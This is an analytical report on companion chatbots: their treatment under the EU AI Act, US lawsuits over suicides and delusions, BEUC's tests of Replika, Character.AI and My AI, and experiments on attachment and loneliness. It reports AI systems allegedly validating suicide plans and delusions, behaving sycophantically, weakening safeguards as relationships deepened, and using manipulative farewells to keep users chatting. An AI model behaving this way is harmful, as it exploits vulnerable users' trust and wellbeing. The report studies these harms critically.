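Point 1(c) of Annex III, on emotion recognition, seems the entry most likely to cover companion chatbots. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, so an app that says "you sound sad tonight" qualifies only if it bases that on biometric data. The Commission's examples include a call-centre system that judges customers' moods from tone, pitch and volume, and a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from voice or heart rate.

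If someone types "I can't stop crying", the chatbot infers sadness from the meaning of the words, which are not biometric data. One of the Commission's examples for a neighbouring entry, on biometric categorisation, supports this reading. A moderation tool that scans text for extreme content may reveal political opinions, but the Commission places it outside that entry because it uses no biometric data.

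A companion chatbot's risk tier depends more on its interface than on its relationship with the user. The European Commission accepts that a companion could be high-risk if its provider intends it to infer emotions from voice or video calls. Adding a voice mode that detects distress could therefore move an app up a tier, while a text version with the same persona and memory stayed in the lower one. A text app could conceivably qualify as high-risk if it measured how its users type, because the Commission counts keystroke patterns among the behavioural features that biometric systems can use. A company that wanted to avoid the high-risk duties could leave out the typing measurement and lose very little.

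Point 1(c) also addresses the Commission's worries that emotion recognition is intrusive, has a doubtful scientific basis and works unreliably across cultures and situations, whereas a companion app may do the most harm when it reads its user correctly. Teo and colleagues distinguish emotion recognition from "emulated empathy", in which a chatbot produces language that appears caring and so draws out further disclosure. They argue that rules about reading people's inner states from outside do not fit this second activity. The text of point 1(c) supports their argument, since it would cover a system that analysed a user's voice without appearing to care, but not one that appeared caring and only read the user's messages.

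### Disclosure

That leaves Article 50, which requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. If the system is meant for groups who are vulnerable because of age or disability, the provider must take their characteristics into account. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers both companion apps and general assistants.

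The European Commission takes relationships into account when interpreting the duty in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission accepts that a notice at the start of each conversation can inform users, but warns that it may not be enough when the interaction continues over time. If users are in emotional distress or at risk of becoming attached, the provider may have to keep reminding them. A bond with the user can therefore make this EU rule stricter, but only by requiring more reminders.

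Reminders that a chatbot is software probably do little about attachment, because most people who download a companion app already know this. Teo and colleagues argue that disclosure assumes a rational user who acts on facts, whereas people form bonds with chatbots despite knowing what they are. They would prefer providers to explain how they train and adjust their chatbots, and the possible benefits and dangers of using them. That would tell users something new, but more information may not help someone who finds it hard to stop using an app.

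### The Commission's first review

The Commission must check every year whether the bans in Article 5 and the uses listed in Annex III need changing. Companion and therapy chatbots came up in two ways in its first report, published on 20 May 2026.

One member state, which the European Commission does not name, asked whether therapy chatbots that fall outside the Medical Device Regulation should be high-risk. Companies present these chatbots as well-being tools, but they still affect decisions about mental health. A public consultation in June and July 2025 drew 547 responses. Respondents repeatedly raised concerns about companion and mental support chatbots, in connection with both the bans and Annex III, and some also asked about dark patterns and addictive design. Only around 20% of respondents suggested additions to Annex III, though the Commission counted those who left the question blank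 as satisfied with the list.

The Commission answered that existing law covers part of the problem. Therapy chatbots that qualify as medical devices must follow the device rules. The most harmful of the others may fall under the two bans, and any that recognise emotions from biometric data may be high-risk. Disclosure reduces some of the remaining risk. The Commission also pointed to data protection law and to the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, though it is unclear how much of that Act applies to a private conversation with a chatbot. It acknowledged that most therapy chatbots outside the device rules fit no current use case in Annex III.

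Even so, the Commission chose to monitor companion chatbots and collect more evidence. The high-risk rules were not yet in force, and many member states thought it premature to amend the high-risk list before anyone had applied it. The Commission also read the Act as requiring any added use to pose a demonstrable risk comparable to those already on the list, which novelty and public concern do not establish.

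The Commission's own search for evidence was not well suited to companion chatbots. It analysed 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, drawn from an OECD database that collects mainly media reports. It flagged sexual deepfakes, scams and political disinformation, but not companions. The Commission admits that the summaries were brief and the data incomplete. The database also records events, such as a deepfake or a fraud, so it is likely to miss a user who gradually stops seeing other people, which is unlikely to make the news. The public consultation closed in July 2025, about a month before the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, so responses could not take the lawsuit into account.

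Waiting was defensible on the evidence available in mid-2025, but the Commission's plan for getting better evidence is less convincing. It expects to learn more once the high-risk rules apply, yet most companion providers fall outside those rules and will not have to keep the logs or carry out the risk assessments that could show a regulator what their products do. The next annual assessment is due in 2026, and the Commission has promised to pay particular attention to the systems it flagged.

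### What the Commission cannot change by itself

Better evidence might still not be enough to add companion chatbots to Annex III. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the annex through a delegated act, which doesn't require a full new law. But it can do so only if the new use poses a risk at least equivalent to those already listed and falls within one of the eight existing areas.

Companionship does not obviously belong in any of the areas listed in Annex III. Fitting it under "essential private services" would be a considerable stretch, because the current entries in that area, such as credit scores, insurance pricing and emergency calls, deal mainly with who gets a service and on what terms. Anyone can download a companion chatbot, and its danger lies in using it too much. *Playing Games with My Heart* recommends adding relationship-forming services to Annex III, which would therefore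 probably require the European Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to review the areas themselves, but it could propose a new area earlier. It is hard to predict how long the change would take after that. The original Act took about three years, from its proposal in 2021 to publication in July 2024 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025), while the 2026 amendments took only eight months.

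Those amendments also show that legislators can act on a new harm when they agree about it. In its review, the Commission found that Article 5 did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The legislators had already agreed to ban both. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) covers systems whose providers intend them to produce such material, and systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which this is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The second part could help anyone drafting a rule for companion chatbots, because it makes providers responsible for foreseeable results whatever purpose they declare. But the same wording would leave more room for dispute if it referred to emotional dependence, because an unhealthy attachment is much harder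 to recognise than an illegal image.

### When the duties apply

The amendments, which also postponed the high-risk duties, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), less than a week before the first of those duties would have applied. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives a separate date for the new bans in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

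| Rules | Apply from | Original date, if changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 | |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | |
| Disclosure to users of chatbots | 2 August 2026 | |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as ranking applicants | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
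| High-risk duties for regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

Until December 2027, then, the applicant ranker and the companion app differ under the Act mostly in what their providers have to prepare for. The bans on manipulation and exploitation have applied since early 2025, but the rules for enforcing them only took effect in August 2026, so regulators have had little time to test either ban on a companion app.

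### The separate track for general-purpose models

Most companion apps run on a large language model, and the Act regulates such models separately from the products built on them. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must identify, assess and reduce that risk. These duties follow from what the model can do, so declared purpose matters much less here.

The details are in a Code of Practice from July 2025, which providers can sign to show they comply. The Code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside dangers such as cyberattacks. Other provisions bear more directly on companions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the risks to consider may include risks to public mental health, and the relevant capabilities include those "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive". Providers must report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's mental health,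 if they have reason to think the model contributed directly or indirectly. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the Code since 2 August 2026.

This track covers part of what the tiers leave out, but the Code describes harmful manipulation mainly as a threat to large populations or to people who make high-stakes decisions. That description fits a model that helps run a disinformation campaign better than one that thousands of separate users each come to depend on, although the mental health provision might cover the second case. The duty falls on the company that makes the model. The Code places no duties on a small firm for giving someone else's model a name, a memory and an affectionate persona, even though these may be the features that foster attachment.

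Developers have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would deal with it through other means, such as its rules for model behaviour and limits on political campaigning. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings.

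For a companion user, the two companies' decisions differ less than they seem to. OpenAI limits its framework to severe harm, and Google DeepMind's threshold also concerns severe harm. Neither threshold is designed to detect one person's growing dependence on a chatbot. A developer that has signed the Code must still assess its most capable models in Europe for harmful manipulation, even if its own framework leaves out persuasion.

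## What harms have been linked to companion apps, and how strong is the link?

The European Commission did not flag companion chatbots in its search for incidents, but plaintiffs have filed dozens of complaints in American courts about chatbots that people confided in. The complaints describe suicides, delusions and a killing. In the best-known cases, no court has decided whether the chatbot caused the harm. Most of the recent suits concern ChatGPT, a general assistant, rather than an app sold for companionship.

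### The Character.AI cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. According to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*, she alleged that one of its chatbots had drawn him into sexualised exchanges and prompted him to kill himself. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) mentions that Setzer had been struggling with his mental health. The defence would surely have raised this at trial.

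In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she accepted that the app could count as a product where the claims concerned its design. Because a judge has to assume at that point that the complaint's allegations are true, Conway did not decide what had happened to Setzer or why.

Garcia's suit will probably never reach a verdict. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that in January 2026 Garcia reached an agreement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, and that the same defendants settled four other cases. The court dismissed her suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case. The other families had sued in Colorado, New York and Texas, and none of the court documents disclosed the terms,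 according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). A settlement is not an admission, since a company may settle because it expects to lose or because a public trial about a child's death would damage it whatever the jury decided.

### Raine and the other ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for homework. In a complaint filed in August 2025, his parents say that the conversations grew friendlier and he began to open up about his life. According to the complaint, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. His parents also allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and validated his plans.

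OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued in its answer that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It added that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. Both sides could be right about the messages, since a chatbot can repeatedly refer someone to a helpline and still discuss suicide methods in between. They disagree mainly about how the messages affected him.

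No court has settled that either. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026), dated 3 February, grouped Raine's case with eleven others and paused all twelve until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping, and Adam's father opposed it. By December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, the stricter standards of product liability law would not apply to OpenAI.

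These cases also involve adults. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a summary on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, covers eight of the original twelve. Five of the eight are over deaths, and three of the people who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. According to the blog, its figures come from the plaintiffs' own motion, a partisan document.

In that motion, the plaintiffs' lawyers told San Francisco Superior Court that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency. The features they listed were persistent memory for intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a push to keep conversations going and round-the-clock availability. Several of these also count towards the upper relational tiers in *Alignment Is Not Enough*. If the lawyers are right about the design, a product sold for homework and office work had many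 of the defining features of a companion app.

### What regulators have decided

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has gone further than the American courts by fining Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million in May 2025. According to *Synthetic Empathy* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC and a law clinic at Sciences Po, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and did too little to check users' ages. The Garante therefore found that Luka had broken data protection law, but it made no finding that Replika had left anyone dependent or unwell.

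The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has mostly requested information from companies. In September 2025 it ordered seven of them, including Character Technologies, OpenAI, Meta and Snap, to explain how they measure and limit harm to children from chatbots that act as companions. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. Earlier that year it had referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department, citing alleged risks to young users, but neither the referral nor the orders were findings against a company.

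American states have been more aggressive. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe. They cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was making users dependent, but they also complain about bad tax advice, the use of children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes.

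This approach may be easier to win with than a wrongful death claim, because a state that alleges deception has to show that the company's statements were misleading but probably doesn't have to show that ChatGPT caused any particular death. A win could therefore leave causation unsettled. So far the litigation has been procedural. In September a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

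### Four routes to harm

The complaints often combine several kinds of harm, and some of them have little to do with a relationship.

**Harmful content in a single reply.** The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If that is what happened, the harm didn't require a bond with the chatbot, because a first-time user could have received the same schedule. A Florida pastor's case is less clear-cut. He alleges that ChatGPT often mixed dangerous medical advice with spiritual guidance, which led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The advice would have been wrong for anybody, but the spiritual tone may have made him more willing to follow it.

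**Reinforcement of a belief.** Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Two lawsuits allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions, one by validating his belief that his mother was spying on him and the other by convincing him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". A court has allowed one of the suits to continue (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In another case, a Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

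This route needs repeated conversation, but it doesn't obviously need affection, since a user may treat the chatbot as an oracle or a fellow investigator rather than a friend. The route may not need much time, either. In the Lebanese case that Focal News reports, a 15-year-old had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork and questions about faith. His family alleges that it acted as a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. His father says that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The boy died in April 2026, less than a month after the suit says he began to express suicidal thoughts.

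**Emotional dependence** by definition requires a relationship. In the lawsuits, it mostly serves to explain why someone kept talking to a chatbot that was making things worse and why nobody else noticed, and is seldom the injury itself. Courts are therefore learning little about the more ordinary case of a user who is physically safe but sees friends less and cannot cut down. The people in these lawsuits are probably not typical of dependent users, because observable harm is rarer than reliance.

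**Distress when a product changes.** This harm also depends on the user having a relationship with the product. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. The cause is easier to establish than it is for dependence, because a company changes the product for many users at once on a known date, and complaints follow within hours, as they did during the Character.AI outages that AISI tracked. It is much less clear how long the distress lasts and whether it does serious damage.

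A single case can involve several routes to harm. Adam Raine's parents say that a chatbot became his confidant, validated his plans, and gave him specific information that it should never have given him. A rule against giving that information would apply to any chatbot, however little the user cared about it, but a rule about relationships would have to apply earlier, when a homework tool was turning into a confidant.

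### A wrongful arrest for comparison

Analytic tools can also seriously harm people. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face-recognition software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photo, and a security contractor who had only watched the video then picked him out of a set of photographs. The police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later. In 2024, Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest people based on a face-recognition match alone.

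The police ran the search in March 2019, ten months before the arrest, so the harm took longer to develop than some of the chatbot conversations in the lawsuits lasted. It was also only partly visible. Williams knew at once that the police had the wrong man, but he learned about the software only from what the detectives showed and told him, and a suspect can't challenge a match without knowing about it.

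The link to harm is easier to prove in Williams's case than in Adam Raine's. Anyone could compare the picture from the shop with Williams's face and see two different men. It is also fairly clear that he would not have been arrested without the facial recognition match, because the police had no other reason to look at him. Responsibility was still open to argument, since detectives chose to rely on a weak match, but nobody could seriously dispute that the match had led to the arrest. OpenAI can argue that Raine might have died anyway, and his parents have no similarly direct evidence to rebut that.

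But this contrast isn't strictly between analytic tools and chatbots. The epilepsy case looks more like Williams's than Raine's. A neurologist could compare the schedule ChatGPT allegedly gave her with normal practice, and her family could try to show that she followed it. Harm is harder to prove when it comes from many messages that are individually unremarkable, whatever kind of product sent them. This includes belief reinforcement and dependence, but not a single dangerous answer from a companion app.

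### What happened when BEUC tested three chatbots

Tests can at least show how a chatbot behaves over several weeks. For *Synthetic Empathy*, researchers played three invented users in unscripted sessions of about 30 minutes, over six weeks between December 2025 and the end of January 2026. "Mark", who wanted a girlfriend, talked to Replika. "Maya", who needed advice about an abusive relationship, talked to a "therapist" character on Character.AI. "Anna", a minor, used Snapchat's My AI.

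Replika was cautious at first. It rejected explicit violence, refused sexual content involving minors, and sent helpline numbers when Mark said he was suicidal. But it became romantic although it was set to "friend", and it proposed dates and places itself. When Mark imagined a kidnapping, it first tried to dissuade him but contributed suggestions in later sessions. When he said during a romantic conversation that he sometimes wanted to beat women, it validated his feelings. Prompts to buy the paid version became more frequent when emotional or sexual engagement was high.

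Character.AI's therapist character used appropriate terms, such as "abuse" and "manipulation", but did little else. It did not press Maya to contact anyone when she described violence, suicidal thoughts or danger to a child, and it assured her that nobody else would hear about their conversations. The app constantly displayed a notice that the character was not a real person, but the character gave inconsistent answers about whether it was a professional. After Maya stopped using the app for a while, the company emailed her to bring her back.

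My AI did best. It refused to flirt with Anna and kept pointing her towards trusted adults and crisis services, even when the tester persisted. Its main fault was sometimes ending conversations abruptly when she was in distress. But it was no better than Character.AI at keeping children out. Both rejected a user who gave an age below the limit, then let the user register with the same email address and a higher age, although Character.AI required an extra step. Replika blocked the email address.

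The ranking of the three deserves some caution, because BEUC tested each persona on only one chatbot. My AI might have handled Maya badly, and Replika might have treated a less aggressive user differently. The researchers acknowledge that results can vary with the version and language, and that tests with simulated users may overstate or understate what happens to real ones.

They are less careful in their recommendations, where they write that the tests showed how easily users fall into anxiety, dependency and addictive use. The tests could not show that, because Mark, Maya and Anna were fictional users played by people as part of their job. The researchers did find that Replika's safeguards weakened as the relationship developed, which a check of its first few replies would have missed. This suggests that an assessor grading risk has to test a companion app over weeks.

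### How many users show warning signs

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The percentages in the table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, the figure in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

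| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

These figures are shares of users and of messages. OpenAI gave none for conversations. The two columns don't always measure the same thing. For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users fall into more than one category, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the same 1.2 million people appear every week. If the people change from week to week, the yearly total is much larger.

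OpenAI also warns about false positives, which matter a lot when the thing measured is rare. Suppose 0.10% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and the company's system catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would report a rate of about 0.15%, and a third of the people it flagged would be false positives.

The attachment figure is smaller than AISI's finding that 8% of British respondents use AI for emotional purposes every week. OpenAI was counting something narrower, such as an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. Together, the figures suggest that most people who use chatbots for emotional purposes don't show this kind of attachment in any given week, although the populations differ and OpenAI was assessing its own product.

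The same post comes closer to an admission than the court filings do. OpenAI tested its models on conversations it had selected as likely to go wrong. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standard in only 27% of those about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and in 50% of those about emotional reliance. An update raised the scores to 92% and 97%. OpenAI estimates that the update cut substandard replies in real use by 65% to 80%, but it did not publish how common they had been. It also did not report whether users were any better off. The standard itself is somewhat uncertain, since the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

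### Why none of this proves causation

Even a large number of lawsuits could not show whether chatbots raise or lower the overall number of deaths, because lawyers choose cases in which someone used a chatbot and something terrible followed. People who had the same conversations and recovered don't sue, and neither do people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide.

OpenAI's percentages have a different weakness, the lack of a comparison group. Many of ChatGPT's 800 million users would be planning suicide or becoming manic even if it had never existed, and some probably open the app because they are already in distress. The figures show how many people in danger use the chatbot, but not how many of them it put in danger. They are still a good reason to demand that it respond well to these people.

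Randomised trials can't practically test whether companion apps increase suicide, because suicide is too rare. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so researchers would need roughly three million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase in that rate. It would also be unethical to assign people to use a chatbot that researchers thought might lead some of them to kill themselves. Trials can only measure more common outcomes, such as loneliness or time spent with friends, as the existing experiments on attachment do.

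For rarer harms, the most promising evidence would come from changes that companies make anyway. If a company introduces long-term memory in some countries months before others, researchers could compare how psychiatric admissions or crisis calls changed in the two groups. If an update makes a chatbot less sycophantic, signs of delusion among existing users should fall if sycophancy was contributing to them. A larger drop among the heaviest users would strengthen the case. OpenAI has the data to study its own update this way.

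The lawsuits may provide better evidence than the statistics about what caused one person's death. A chat history records what someone was thinking, often hour by hour, and families seldom have such a record after a suicide. A psychiatrist could look for when a plan first appeared, who raised it, and whether the person seemed to hesitate before the chatbot replied, but would still have to judge what might have happened without the chatbot. The plaintiffs' lawyers in San Francisco expect to obtain terabytes of data from OpenAI before any trial. If that data includes internal studies of users, those studies could be more useful than any single chat history.

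## Do people become attached to these systems, and does it leave them better or worse off?

People do become attached to chatbots, sometimes within a month, but it is harder to tell whether this leaves them better or worse off. A conversation relieves loneliness that day, yet the heaviest users tend to be lonelier after several weeks, and it is unclear how much of that loneliness the chatbot causes.

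### Attachment after a month of conversation

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend people. They applied a steering vector, an adjustable change to a model's internal activity, to the open model Llama 3.1 70B. At the warm end of the range, the model joked, claimed to have emotions and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user, while at the cold end it was formal and distant.

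The participants were the 2,028 British adults whom AISI had asked about emotional uses of AI. Each talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The version was assigned at random, as were the topic (emotional matters or British politics) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

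People who talked to a warm version of the model were 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people who talked to a cold version, and felt 10 points better understood, on scales from 0 to 100. They also relied on the model slightly more. Their interest in seeking AI companionship in future was 6 points higher, but a single conversation with a warm version had no clear effect on that interest a month later.

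Sadness at parting grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, while enjoyment fell. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues relate this to research on addiction, which separates wanting something from liking it. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person showed this pattern.

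This is weaker evidence of dependence than it sounds, because "wanting" here means sadness when conversations ended. People can be sad when something ends and still be able to give it up. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a smaller experiment from 2024 in which participants reported more attachment after five weeks of assigned social and emotional AI use, but no measurable increase in dependence.

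In the British trial, attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting and was lower at the warmest one, perhaps because people found so much warmth off-putting. The median model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from the neutral setting to that peak. Memory made little difference to attachment, although *Alignment Is Not Enough* counts it towards the upper relational tiers.

When the study ended, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. Their odds were twice those of people who had talked to it only once, so politeness probably doesn't explain all the goodbyes. But people were not randomly assigned between the studies, and those who had used warm versions were no more likely overall to say goodbye than those who had used cold ones.

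### When a company changes the companion

Long-standing users can be far more attached than people in a trial. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports two surveys of Replika users. In the first, 101 users rated themselves closer to Replika than to a close friend, and only close family ranked higher. In the second, 120 users rated how much they would mourn various losses. Replika averaged 64 out of 100, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Both surveys recruited volunteers from fan communities, and almost half of those in the second saw Replika as a partner, so the results don't show how strong such bonds usually are.

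In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because children could reach sexual content. Luka, Replika's developer, responded by removing erotic role play worldwide. Companions that had flirted with users now told them "let's change the subject". De Freitas and colleagues used software to classify the emotions in 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February. After the change, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts stayed higher for almost all of the rest of February, when the study period ended.

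The negative share did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very likely caused the reaction. The paper also concludes that users' mental health deteriorated, which is harder to establish from posts. The software detects sadness and anger in a text but cannot distinguish a grieving partner from an annoyed customer who paid for a feature and lost it. Luka restored the feature in March for people who had signed up before February.

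Users of a general assistant can react similarly. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises later work by De Freitas and colleagues, who examined 54,861 posts about Replika's change and the launch of GPT-5. After both events, people more often wrote in terms of loss and asked for the old version back. The paper also describes a preprint on 30 disruptions across several platforms, which found that expressions of anxiety, grief and suicidal thoughts on Reddit rose immediately. Neither analysis can show how many of these people became ill.

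### Keeping users from leaving

Some companion apps put emotional pressure on users who try to log off. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of them, an average of 37% of the replies were manipulative. Some appealed to the user's guilt, others hinted at something the user would miss, and a few role-played holding the user back by force. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

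The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people talking by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after the neutral farewell. They stayed for 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing", and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. The other four replies also kept people longer, though by less. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, not enjoyment. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

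An extra minute or so is a small effect, and part of it came from people arguing with the chatbot. The experiment is also weak evidence about attachment, because the participants had used the companion for only 15 minutes. A regulator could use it to show that a manipulative technique changes behaviour, but would still have to show significant harm under the AI Act. User complaints would not be a good guide to which techniques to investigate, because the reply that kept people longest drew negative reactions from only 4% of those who answered it.

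### Relief on the day

The warmth that fosters attachment also seems to relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after spending 15 minutes on one of several activities.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI chatbot | 54 | 34 | 27 |
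| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 43 | 33 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38 | 31 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 32 | 29 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41 | 46 |

The chatbot did about as well as another person, but that person was a stranger from the same online panel, and typing to a stranger is a minimal form of human company. The groups were also small, because the researchers excluded more than half of the 601 people they recruited.

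A larger experiment with 1,381 people examined why companion chatbots reduce loneliness. All of them talked to GPT-4, which had different instructions for each group. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 9 points and a formal assistant by 2, while a chatbot that could only do simple tasks such as arithmetic had no effect. People felt much more "heard" by the companion than by the assistant (71 points against 25), and this accounted for most of the companion's greater effect on loneliness.

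De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long study. Of the people who completed it, 314 talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day, and 362 only reported how lonely they felt. Talking lowered loneliness from 37 to 31 on average, with some relief every day. But the group that only reported its loneliness also became less lonely during the week, and the gap between the groups did not widen. The relief seems to have come back with each conversation without building up over the week.

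Over longer periods, contact with a person may relieve loneliness more than contact with an AI companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion did. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

### Heavier use over a month

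In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 completed the study.

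On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that a holiday or the change of season could explain both changes, because the study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

More troublingly, people who spent longer using ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less, and reported more emotional dependence and compulsive use. The association was strongest for dependence (regression coefficient 0.10) and weaker for socialising (−0.05) and loneliness (0.03). Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, ranging from 1 minute to almost 28 across individuals.

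Comparisons between the randomised groups did not show that a more human-seeming chatbot is worse for users. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. However, the engaging voice led people to talk for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text, and comparing people at equal use leaves out any effect of that extra time.

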